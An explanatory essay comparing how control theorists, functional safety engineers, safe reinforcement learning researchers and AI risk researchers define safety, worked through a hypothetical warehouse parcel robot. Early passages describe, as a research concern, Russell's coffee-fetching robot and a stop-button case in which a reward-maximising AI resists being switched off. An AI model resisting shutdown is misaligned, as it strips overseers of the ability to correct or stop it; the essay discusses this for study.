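# Different meanings of safety, robustness and alignment in control, robotics and AI risk research

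## Four research communities and one robot to compare them on

Four research communities study the safety of machines that act without a person at the controls: control theorists and roboticists, functional safety engineers, reinforcement learning researchers, and researchers concerned with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They all use words such as "safety", "robustness", "alignment", "risk" and "failure", but often mean different things by them. A control theorist who calls a robot safe has usually proved something about how it moves. A safety engineer who calls it safe has compared an estimate of its risk with the level that society tolerates, and a researcher worried about advanced AI may be referring to the robot's goals.

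In *A tale of two research communities* (2020), a University of York blog post, Francis Rhys Ward described one of these divides for researchers on both sides. He observed that two communities say they work on "AI safety". One consists of safety engineers, who have long experience with real autonomous systems. They usually set safety requirements and then produce evidence, from testing, verification and expert knowledge, that the system meets them. The other community is younger and concerned with AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. Ward described its central problem as how to get machines to want to do what people want them to do.

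Ward illustrated that problem with a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee, an example he took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot that maximises its expected reward for coffee cannot collect the reward once it is switched off, so it has an incentive to prevent that. Ward wrote that such a robot will incapacitate anyone who tries to switch it off. This claim is too strong, because the robot would also have to foresee being switched off, connect that with the lost reward and have some means of resisting. The example still shows a problem that can arise without any part breaking, which an engineer who looks only for broken parts would miss.

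The post is one person's rough classification. It does not list control theory as a community, and it mentions reinforcement learning only as the framework whose incentives worry Ward's second group. Adding both fields as separate groups makes four to compare.

### What each group builds, and what it counts as success

Control theory is the mathematics of steering changing systems by feedback, repeatedly measuring the system and correcting it. Control theorists and the roboticists who work with them usually build controllers from equations that describe how the machine moves, and they hope to end with a guarantee. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey that tries to give control and reinforcement learning a common language, calls this traditional approach model-driven. The approach uses a given model of the machine and provides guarantees for known operating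 conditions. These guarantees hold only where the model and conditions do, so a proof for a dry floor does not cover a wet one.

Functional safety engineers limit the risk from malfunctioning electrical, electronic and software systems in trains, cars, aircraft and industrial plant. Much of what they produce is analysis. They identify what could go wrong and which safeguard addresses it, and they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Those who work on autonomous driving must also deal with cars that cannot cope with the road ahead even though every part works as built. Functional safety engineers succeed when the risk is low enough to accept. The National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of commercial jets, whose fatality risk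 in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase the total numerical reward it receives for its actions. Safe reinforcement learning also limits cost or risk, or forbids certain states. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying the safety constraints "during training and deployment". For a physical robot, the constraints are harder to satisfy during training, because an untrained agent begins with more or less random actions. This community mostly builds algorithms, and it judges them on both the reward the agent earns and the cost it accumulates.

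AI risk research aims to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Most of its practitioners call the field AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that recast the concern as five technical problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, say the field produces theoretical work on aligning advanced systems with human interests, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for interpreting what goes on inside a model, and proposals for governance. Success is hard to define and even harder to measure, because the catastrophe has not happened and another year without it is little evidence about systems more capable than the present ones.

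The National Academies committee compares the standards of machine learning and safety engineering. The best image classifier it cites labels 97 percent of the pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is thirty million times higher, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a single component's test score and the second is a requirement for a whole system. The committee advises designing systems that reach the low rate with components that cannot, for instance by adding radar to a camera. The comparison still shows that the two fields are used to different standards, since a result that counts as a success in a machine learning paper would be too weak even to begin a discussion about certification.

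None of the four groups is uniform. In control theory, robust control looks for one fixed controller that withstands every disturbance up to a stated bound, while adaptive control retunes the controller as the machine runs. In safe reinforcement learning, Kushwaha and colleagues repeat an older classification in which some researchers impose explicit limits, others optimise for the worst case, and others penalise variable outcomes or the risk of very bad ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) devotes a section to what "safe" means, and allows for limits that hold on average, with some probability, or in every state. Functional safety engineers whose background is in component faults now share standards committees and projects with people whose main concern is perception systems that misinterpret a street scene. In AI risk research, Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus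 on what makes a topic part of AI safety.

Some people also belong to more than one group. Ward had worked in a safety assurance programme and was moving to research on how AI can learn human values. Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac draw on both control theory and AI safety. In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), they treat a driverless car that approaches stopped traffic and a chatbot that tells a child how to heat food as two cases of one problem, in which an action that looks harmless now can make an accident unavoidable later. A workshop at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, described in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), brought together researchers with United States funding for safe learning-enabled systems and a wider pool of people who study AI safety. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys ways to use control theory to steer a language model's output away from unwanted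 content. However, these are links between individuals and at meetings, and the National Academies committee found minimal interaction between machine learning and safety engineering as communities.

### A parcel robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels through a warehouse where people also work. It moves at 2 metres per second, about the pace of a slow jog. It brakes at 2 m/s² on a dry floor and 1 m/s² on a wet one. It has a stop button that workers can press. Its control software uses reinforcement learning and receives a reward for each parcel the robot scans at the dock.

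A machine that moves at speed *v* and slows at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). The robot therefore needs 1 metre to stop on the dry floor and 2 metres on the wet one, measured from the moment the brakes take hold.

Control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers describe such a machine in nearly the same terms. The **state** is the information about the present that one needs, along with future commands and outside influences, to work out what happens next: here the robot's position, speed and load, and where the people are. A **disturbance** is an influence that the robot cannot set, such as a worker who steps out from behind a shelf or a crate that is heavier on one side. Brunke and colleagues write the relation as

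x(k+1) = f( x(k), u(k), w(k) )

where *x* is the state, *u* the command to the motors and brakes, *w* the disturbance and *k* the number of the time step. The function *f* stands for the physics. With steps of a tenth of a second and full braking, a speed of 2.0 m/s becomes 1.8 m/s at the next step on the dry floor and 1.9 m/s on the wet one. If the robot can measure how wet the floor is, the wetness can go into the state. If it cannot, a puddle is one more disturbance.

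A **policy** is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Control theorists call the same rule a controller or a control law.

The **reward** is the number that the learning system is trained to maximize. Control theorists more often write the task as a cost to minimize, which is equivalent to maximizing a reward with the opposite sign. A low cost in a control paper therefore generally means that the robot does its task well. In a safe reinforcement learning paper, the reward measures how well the robot does its task, and "cost" is a separate number that might count entries into unsafe states, so a low cost means that the robot seldom does anything forbidden.

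A **constraint** is a limit that the policy has to respect however much reward it could gain by breaking it. Examples for the warehouse are "stay at least half a metre from every person" and a cap on motor torque. Bajcsy and Fisac match human values to the objective, which a system should pursue as well as it can, and human needs to the constraints, which it must never violate. On that reading, the robot should deliver as promptly as it can without injuring anyone. Researchers disagree about how strictly a constraint should bind, and many safe reinforcement learning methods limit only an average.

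Safety engineers use a second set of terms, defined in international standards. **Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A **hazard** is a "potential source of harm", according to Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. The entry adds that the kind of hazard can be named, as in "crushing hazard" or "electric shock hazard". **Risk**, in Electropedia's *risk* (2013), is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In the warehouse, the robot's moving mass is a hazard and a broken foot is a harm. The risk depends on how often the robot runs into feet and how hard. Water on the floor raises the probability of harm. A lower speed limit reduces both probability and severity, but the hazard remains.

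In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, "risk" can also refer to the spread of the total reward or to its worst outcomes, so a policy can be risky even if the only possible harm is late parcels. In "AI risk", the word refers to catastrophe.

A **requirement** is a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' needs. "The robot shall stop before it touches a person" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the floor surface, which affects how quickly the robot can stop. It also assumes that the robot can recognize a person. *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, an interview-based article from the National Academies, describes, as one danger, a factory robot that mistakes a worker for an object to be moved. Such a robot might not brake for the worker even if its brakes worked perfectly.

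Now ask each group whether the parcel robot is safe. They will hear different questions.

- A control theorist asks whether the controller can keep the robot clear of people from its present state onwards, for every disturbance within stated bounds. The states in which it can do so forever make up a safe set.
- A functional safety engineer asks whether any unreasonable risk remains once the safeguards are in place, whether it comes from a failed brake, a stop button with a loose wire or a sensor that works as built and overlooks someone. The engineer also asks to see the evidence.
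- A safe reinforcement learning researcher asks whether the learned policy delivers parcels while its cost stays under the limit, and whether the cost stayed there during the learning.
- An AI risk researcher asks what the training has made the robot try to do, and whether that is what its operator wants, a property that goes by the name of intent alignment. The stop button raises a further question: pressing it costs the robot reward, so would a more capable robot leave the button alone?

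That last worry applies only to a system that can predict that someone will press the button and act on that prediction. A simple parcel carrier can do neither, but AI risk researchers would use it as a small model of systems that can. A functional safety engineer would treat the same button as a circuit with a failure rate, and testing that circuit would not show whether a learning system had an incentive to keep people away from the button.

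## Safety in control theory and safe reinforcement learning

The control theorist asks whether a controller can keep the parcel robot clear of people from now on. This question goes back to a definition in computer science that has nothing to do with injury. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), Leslie Lamport wanted a practical way to prove that computer processes running at the same time work correctly. He distinguished **safety properties**, which state that something will not happen, from **liveness properties**, which state that something must happen, such as the program finishing.

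Lamport's first example is a buffer with room for a fixed number of messages. One process puts messages in and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first process never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. The processes can take their steps in far too many different orders to test. Lamport wrote down a condition that implies the property, then showed that it holds at the start and that no single step by either process can make it false, so it always holds. Computer scientists call such a condition an invariant.

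Lamport's definition of a safety property does not mention harm or use the word "bad", although people now usually paraphrase such a property as "something bad never happens". An overfull buffer, for example, can violate a safety property without hurting anyone. Some safety properties are also easy to satisfy. A program that runs forever without giving any answer satisfies the property of never stopping with a wrong answer. By the same standard, a parcel robot that never leaves its charging point is safe. Ruling out that robot requires a liveness property, such as "every parcel reaches the dock eventually".

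### Set invariance and the barrier condition

In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) match Lamport's liveness properties to stability in control theory, and his safety properties to **invariance**. A stable system eventually settles where its designer wants it. Invariance means that a system that starts inside a certain set of states never leaves it. Ames and colleagues argue that control theorists have given safety much less attention than stability.

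Some researchers also count stability as a kind of safety. In *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2022), El Mabsout gives the example of an oven, where safe control can mean that the temperature never reaches 400°F, or that it eventually settles at the desired 200°F. Stability matters directly to the rider of a Segway-like vehicle, because an unstable controller lets the vehicle fall over. El Mabsout concludes that the meaning of safe control depends on the specification and the system.

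Ames and colleagues also define safety relatively. They call a system safe *with respect to a set* if every path that starts in the set stays in it, and the set can be any the user of the definition chooses. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves "safe set" for an invariant set that contains only states the constraints permit. By contrast, *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) uses "safe set" for the chosen region before anyone has shown that the system can stay there. Readers of such papers therefore have to check whether "safe" means only that a state satisfies the constraints now, or also that the system can keep satisfying them from there.

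The parcel robot shows why the difference matters. Suppose a worker stands still at a distance *d* straight ahead, and the robot can brake but not steer. A state is permitted if the robot has not touched the worker. When the robot is moving at 2 m/s and *d* is 0.5 m, its state is still permitted, but it needs 1 m to stop on the dry floor, so it will hit the worker whatever the controller does.

Ames and colleagues describe a way to find a smaller set that the robot can stay in. One picks an evasive manoeuvre, here full braking, and gives each state the smallest distance to the worker that the robot would reach while carrying it out. With *v* for the robot's speed and *b* for its maximum deceleration, this number is the distance to the worker minus the stopping distance:

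h = d − v²/(2b)

In words, *h* is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. The states with *h* ≥ 0 make up the safe set.

The controller now has to keep *h* from falling below zero. In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo proved that a set of this kind is invariant exactly when *h* is not decreasing at any point on the boundary, where *h* = 0. His theorem places no condition on *h* at states inside the set. If the controller never let *h* decrease, the robot would have to make an emergency stop even at the far end of the warehouse, because *h* decreases whenever the robot moves towards the worker without braking fully.

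The **control barrier condition** is less strict:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. (The general version replaces *αh* with any strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero at *h* = 0.) The condition allows *h* to decrease, but only slowly when *h* is close to zero. If *h* starts at a positive value *h*₀, it stays at or above *h*₀e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. A function *h* is a **control barrier function** if, in every state under consideration, the machine has an available command that satisfies the condition.

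For the robot, the distance shrinks at the rate *v*, and the speed shrinks at the rate *u*, the deceleration that the controller commands. Differentiating *h* therefore gives

dh/dt = −v + vu/b

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for *u* gives

u ≥ b(1 − αh/v)

With *d* = 2 m, *v* = 2 m/s and *b* = 2 m/s², *h* is 2 − 4/4 = 1 m. If *α* is 1 per second, the robot must brake at 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1 m/s² or more, which is half its maximum. At the same speed with *d* = 3 m, it doesn't have to brake. When *h* is zero, it must brake at the full 2 m/s². The condition never requires more than this inside the safe set, so the brakes can always meet it.

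The designer's choice of *α* affects when and how hard the robot brakes. With *α* = 0.5, the same robot at 2 metres must already brake at 1.5 m/s², while with *α* = 2 it need not brake yet. The safe set and the guarantee that the robot will not hit the worker are the same in each case. But the guarantee only rules out contact, and the worker may want more distance than that. A robot that always braked exactly as hard as the condition requires would keep approaching the worker ever more slowly, without stopping or touching them. If the designer wants the robot to stay half a metre away, that distance must be subtracted from *h*. In the example, *h* then falls to 0.5 metres, and the robot must brake at 1.5 m/s².

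The condition can also be enforced on a policy that someone else has designed or trained. At each moment, a **safety filter** replaces the policy's command with the nearest one that satisfies the condition. If the policy commands 0.3 m/s² of braking where at least 1 m/s² is needed, the filter substitutes 1 m/s², but it would leave a command of 1.5 m/s² unchanged. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

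### What safe reinforcement learning limits

A barrier function requires a model of how the machine moves. Reinforcement learning generally starts without one, and its researchers have defined safety in several ways that do not need it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected reward in problems where it matters to ensure reasonable performance "and/or" respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Later surveys treat this definition as standard. Because of the two uses of "and/or", it could include both a method that performs reasonably well only after deployment and one that never breaks a constraint, even at the start of learning.

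Later surveys found even more variety in what "safe" means. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term "safe RL" "heavily overloaded". They sort its uses into consistent performance, keeping to constraints, pursuing the task's true objective, and allowing a human to intervene. Their own working definition adds the right objective and a means of intervention to García and Fernández's wording. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect definitions of safety that include never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe, acting as humans desire, and being able to undo one's errors. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cover only methods that impose constraints, but report that even these are hard to understand as a whole because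 researchers formulate the constraints in so many ways.

The most common starting point is the **constrained Markov decision process**, which researchers now also apply to language models. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of the next state, which depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit on the total. In its usual form, the agent looks for a policy that makes

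E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

as large as possible while keeping

E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ L

Here *r*ₜ and *c*ₜ are the reward and cost at step *t*, and *L* is the limit. E is the average over everything that could happen under the policy. The discount factor *γ*, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less.

Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still hit someone. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds the robot spends within half a metre of a person, there is no discounting, and the limit is an average of 0.1 seconds per delivery. One policy passes somebody slightly too closely for 0.2 seconds on every delivery but never touches anyone. Another keeps well clear of people on 99 deliveries out of 100, but on the other it pins a worker against a shelf for 8 seconds. The first policy breaks the limit with an average of 0.2 seconds, while the second meets it with an average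 of 0.08 seconds.

Other limits give different verdicts on the same two policies:

| Limit on time within half a metre of a person | Passes too closely, 0.2 s on every delivery | Pins a worker, 8 s on 1 delivery in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 0.1 s per delivery | Breaks it (0.2 s) | Meets it (0.08 s) |
| More than 1 s on at most 1 delivery in 1,000 | Meets it (none) | Breaks it (10 in 1,000) |
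| Average of at most 1 s over the worst 1% of deliveries | Meets it (0.2 s) | Breaks it (8 s) |
| None at all, at any step | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The second and third limits restrict risk, in the sense of rare bad outcomes. They rule out the policy that pins the worker, but they also depend on the period over which the designer measures risk. A limit on probability can apply to a whole delivery or to each step separately, and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give formulas for both. Suppose a policy obeys its constraint with 99.9 percent probability at each step. A one-minute delivery with steps of a tenth of a second has 600 steps. If violations at different steps are independent, about 45 percent of deliveries will contain at least one violation.

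Discounting can also make a safety limit too permissive about later collisions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same short steps, a collision after 30 seconds counts for only about a twentieth as much as an immediate one. If each collision costs 1 and the limit on discounted cost is 0.01, a robot that hits someone 30 seconds into every fifth delivery still meets the limit. Discounting makes sense for rewards that are worth more when they come early, but an injury to a worker is just as bad if it happens 30 seconds later.

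Defenders of the constrained approach can answer that nobody has to choose such a limit. If costs can never be negative, a limit of zero on the average rules out any violation that has a positive probability, which makes it about as strict as the last row of the table. A designer could also assign a far higher cost to contact than to closeness. Both replies are mathematically correct, but Gu and colleagues warn that a limit of zero may lead to very poor rewards. To set the higher cost for contact, the designer must decide how many near misses equal one collision. A limit on the average suits a quantity that people want to keep low on average, such as tyre wear. It doesn't suit even the battery very well, since a robot whose energy use averages just under the battery's capacity could run flat on many trips.

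When a constraint applies matters as much as its form. Some methods guarantee only that the final policy will meet the limit, so the robot may hit people while it learns. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on the warehouse floor. Gu and colleagues therefore treat the amount of experience an agent needs before it meets its limits as a safety question in its own right. Two papers can both report a cost below the limit even if the figure covers only the last hundred deliveries in one and every delivery since the robot was switched on in the other.

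### Being able to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) treats an error as tolerable if the agent can recover from it. Most earlier methods for exploring an unknown environment assumed that the agent could get from any state to any other. This assumption, called ergodicity, fails for a helicopter that has crashed. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, another policy could bring it back to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability takes into account the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

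Moldovan and Abbeel treat safety as a property of policies and reject the more obvious idea of declaring some states safe and others unsafe. Suppose that the parcel robot has a 5 percent chance of getting stuck each time it crosses a ramp, and that δ is 0.8. A policy with four crossings, including the way home, is safe because the robot has an 81 percent chance of not getting stuck. With five crossings the chance falls to 77 percent and the policy is unsafe, so the ramp cannot be called safe or unsafe on its own. A control theorist could reply that including the number of crossings in the state would restore a set of safe states, although the state would then be larger because it would also record what the robot has already done.

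Two further counter-examples concern the agent's ignorance. In the first, a robot enters a room with two exits and knows that one of them leads to a dead end, but not which. A way back certainly exists, but the robot cannot be sure of taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works with high enough probability across all the possibilities. The second shows that planning with an average of the possibilities is not enough. If a gate either always opens or never does, and each is equally likely, then on average it opens half the time. A robot that planned with this average would expect to get through after a few tries, but it has an even chance of being trapped.

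Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, although it excludes some safe policies.

If safety means only being able to return, a robot that runs over someone's foot and then drives home counts as safe, while one that parks harmlessly in a place it cannot leave counts as unsafe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires the agent both to take only steps known to satisfy the safety constraint and to keep a way back.

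### A common scale for the two fields

Brunke and colleagues tried to fit work on safe control and safe reinforcement learning into one optimisation problem. The problem has a model of the robot, a cost function that describes the task, and a set of safety constraints, and any of the three may be partly unknown at the start. The designer combines prior knowledge with data to find a policy.

Brunke and colleagues rank safety constraints on three levels. At the highest level, the system satisfies its constraints at every step. At the middle level, it does so with a stated probability. At the lowest, the designer only encourages the system to satisfy them, for example by penalising violations. Their lowest level includes the standard constraint of safe reinforcement learning, a limit on expected total cost. Methods that combine learning with control theory typically reach the upper two levels.

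The scale ranks kinds of guarantee, which makes it easier to see what a paper offers, but a higher level does not always mean fewer injuries. A robot whose safety proof assumes the wrong braking strength could hurt more people than a robot that has no proof but has made a million deliveries without incident. Brunke and colleagues' formal problem also assumes direct, possibly noisy measurements of the robot's state and leaves out perception, so it doesn't cover a robot that fails to notice the worker.

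### What "provably safe" claims

*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* aims to "provably enforce safety" even when the model is uncertain. In work of this kind, "provably" means that if the system starts inside a chosen set of states, and the assumptions about the machine and its surroundings hold, it never leaves that set. If one of these conditions is false, the robot can still hit someone even though the proof is correct.

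For the parcel robot, the barrier calculation assumes that the brakes deliver 2 m/s². On the wet floor they deliver only 1 m/s², and the state that had a one-metre margin now has none. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) studied a similar error in a car that follows another. The car violated its safety condition by a greater distance as the road's slope departed further from the assumed slope. Ames and colleagues note that a controller that satisfies the barrier condition will drive the system back towards the safe set if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. This helps a car that has come too close to the one in front, but it cannot undo a robot's collision with a worker.

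The calculation also assumes that the distance measurement is accurate. If the sensor reads 2 metres when the worker is 1.5 metres away, the controller brakes at 1 m/s² when the condition requires 1.5 m/s². *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) strengthens the barrier condition for cases where the state is uncertain.

A proof that models more of the robot's behaviour usually requires a larger safe distance. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) calculates this distance using the robot's maximum acceleration and the controller's cycle time, which is the delay between one decision and the next. Suppose the parcel robot can accelerate at 1 m/s² and decides ten times a second. In the worst case, it speeds up for a tenth of a second, covering about 0.2 metres and reaching 2.1 m/s before it begins to brake. It therefore needs about 1.3 metres in total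 to stop, compared with 1 metre under the simpler formula.

Even with a perfect model, engineers must still choose which states count as safe. *SC3BF* (2026) discusses an existing barrier function, C3BF, which classifies a state as unsafe whenever the robot's velocity relative to an obstacle points into the cone of directions that lead to a collision, regardless of distance or speed. By that test, a parcel robot driving towards a worker 20 metres away is unsafe even if it could stop within one metre. SC3BF permits some movement towards the obstacle, and more when the obstacle is far away. An engineer using C3BF and another using SC3BF could therefore disagree about whether the same robot is safe in the same situation, without either having made an error.

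A larger set can be as safe as a smaller one. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a valid barrier function can certify at most the largest set in which the system can stay safe. Any smaller set excludes states from which the robot could have stayed safe. The stopping-distance set is the largest possible for a robot that can only brake, but a robot that can also swerve could stay safe from some states outside it.

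Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs "at all times". This is still a kind of invariance, but people's needs determine which states the system must avoid, whereas Lamport's definition and set invariance don't require the forbidden event to matter to anyone. Bajcsy and Fisac also want the system to be able to maintain safety for any conceivable human behaviour, since it can't predict with certainty what a person will do next.

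Taken literally, this requirement is demanding for the parcel robot. It takes one second to stop from 2 m/s, and a worker running towards it at 2 m/s covers 2 metres in that time, so it would have to begin braking when the worker is 3 metres away instead of 1. The worker could still run into the stationary robot, which no braking rule can prevent. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that rigidly pessimistic assumptions about people often make machines overly conservative. Control engineers limit the problem by stating the conditions and behaviour under which they expect the system to operate safely. For the warehouse, they might assume that nobody runs, but the resulting safety proof would not apply if someone did.

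## Safety in functional safety engineering and autonomous driving

If a safety proof assumes that nobody runs in the warehouse, a functional safety engineer will ask how often people do run and how badly the robot could hurt them. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guidance for committees that write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) cites this definition in a proposal for clearer Chinese terminology, because *anquan* can mean either safety or security (protection from deliberate attack).

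The definition accepts that some risk will remain. Suppose a warehouse runs 50 parcel robots for 4,000 hours a year each, and a robot bumps into someone once in every 200,000 hours of operation. The warehouse can then expect one collision a year. The workers and the regulator may tolerate this if the collisions leave bruises, but probably not if they break hips.

The risk people tolerate also changes with the setting. The National Academies committee points out that the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in military and commercial use, and that the Wright brothers accepted a higher risk than passengers would now. A machine can therefore become unsafe, in this sense, even if the machine itself stays the same. In control theory, by contrast, a change in public opinion would not affect a proof that a robot stays inside a chosen set of states.

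The two approaches can also differ on whether a robot may touch anyone. The stopping-distance calculation in the previous section ruled out all contact. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that use AI, describes a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, ISO/TS 15066, which tabulates how much force, pressure and energy the human body can withstand. A gentle bump may be acceptable under such limits.

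### The chain of definitions in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The engineer Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen set out its main definitions, each of which depends on others. In the summary by Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, they run roughly as follows:

- **Harm** is physical injury or damage to persons.
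- **Malfunctioning behaviour** is a failure, or behaviour that departs from what the designers intended.
- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour.
- A **hazardous event** is a hazard combined with an operational situation, such as brake failure on a steep hill.
- **Risk** has its usual meaning of probability combined with severity.
- **Unreasonable risk** is risk that people judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".
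- **Safety** is the absence of unreasonable risk.

These definitions are narrower than Guide 51's in two ways. Harm covers only people, so a car that crushes an empty parked car has done no harm in the standard's sense. A hazard also requires a malfunction. If the parcel robot were a road vehicle, a jammed brake would count as a hazard, but a wet floor that doubled the stopping distance would not if the brakes worked as designed. Koopman and Widen conclude that the standard implicitly assumes that a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

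The last two definitions also depend on a moral judgement. Engineers can estimate how often a brake will jam, but they can't measure whether society finds the resulting injuries acceptable.

### Integrity levels and reliability

Once engineers identify a hazard, they specify a safety function to control it. On the parcel robot, one function is the circuit that stops the motors when someone presses the stop button. Engineers give the function a **safety integrity level** (SIL), usually from 1 to 4, which determines how strictly they must guard against its failure. The National Academies committee suggests that traffic lights could require SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4. A higher level typically requires more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation.

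A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a specific safety function, not to the whole machine. A robot whose stop button meets SIL 3 can still drive into people if nobody presses the button.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels. Engineers set the level by rating how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the people involved could control the situation. For example, if a car's power steering cuts out but most drivers could still hold the car in its lane, the fault is controllable and requires less mitigation. Koopman and Widen call the controllability rating potentially problematic for driverless cars, because nobody may be there to hold the wheel.

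Safety is different from **reliability**, which is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. The two are easy to confuse because integrity levels concern failures. A delivery robot that delivers every parcel on time by driving at full speed through a crowd is reliable but dangerous. If it never left its charging point, it would hit nobody but would be unreliable.

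Sometimes an engineer has to trade one for the other. Suppose the stop button has two independent circuits. On any given day, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not responding when someone presses the button, and a 1 in 100 chance of stopping the robot for no reason. The engineer can wire them in two ways:

| Wiring | Chance that the button does not work | Chance of an unneeded stop |
|---|---|---|
| Either circuit can stop the robot | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 100 |
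| Both circuits must agree to stop it | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If either circuit can stop the robot, the button protects people far better, but the robot delivers less reliably. Most engineers would accept that trade-off in a warehouse, where an unneeded stop only causes a delay. On a public road, an unneeded stop can cause a rear-end collision.

Standards differ even in their words for things going wrong. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts one set of definitions from a software engineering vocabulary. An **error** is an erroneous state of the system, or a human action, that produces an incorrect result. A **fault** is the form an error takes in the software, and a **failure** is the loss of a required function or the inability to perform it within specified limits. For example, a programmer makes an error by confusing feet with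 metres, the wrong conversion in the code is a fault, and the robot fails when it stops too late. A machine learning researcher would more often use "error" for a wrong answer on a test image, which may not come from a wrong line of code or cause the robot to fail.

### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), extends the approach to vehicles that are dangerous even when they work as their designers intended. It keeps ISO 26262's definitions of risk and safety, but its definition of a hazard refers to the vehicle's hazardous behaviour and doesn't require a malfunction.

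ISO 21448 divides the causes of such behaviour into two groups. If nobody wrote a requirement for wet floors, the parcel robot has an insufficiency of specification. If its camera can't pick out a worker in dim light, it has a performance insufficiency. Either can stay harmless until a **triggering condition** arises, such as a puddle or a broken lamp. The standard also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee.

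Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce their number until no unreasonable risk remains. Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can always finish this before they put cars on the road, because public roads may present a very large number of very rare dangers.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how severe this problem could be. Suppose there are a million different dangerous situations, and a car meets each of them once in ten billion miles on average. The car then meets a dangerous situation about every 10,000 miles. A developer who tests for ten million miles will run into about a thousand situations, almost all different, and fixing every one removes only about a thousandth of the danger. Real danger may be concentrated in far fewer situations, but a developer can't assume that it is.

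UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, puts more weight on what happens after release. It requires developers to monitor safety performance indicators and use field feedback to find new hazards. Its main requirement is a safety case for the whole vehicle and its supporting systems. "Safe" means that the risk left after mitigation meets the safety case's definition of acceptable risk.

UL 4600 also highly recommends adding the risks together. The car industry tends to check each hazard separately, which can hide a large total risk. If a vehicle has 200 unrelated hazards and each causes an injury once in ten million hours, each may look acceptable, but together they cause an injury every 50,000 hours. UL 4600 also covers losses other than human injury, such as dead animals and damaged property.

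UL 4600 gives the people who write the safety case a freedom that is also a weakness. Koopman and Widen note that these writers decide what "safe" means for their vehicle and then argue that the vehicle meets their definition. The standard limits this freedom with long lists of matters to consider, but it does not set one figure that every vehicle must reach.

### What "AI safety" means in a car

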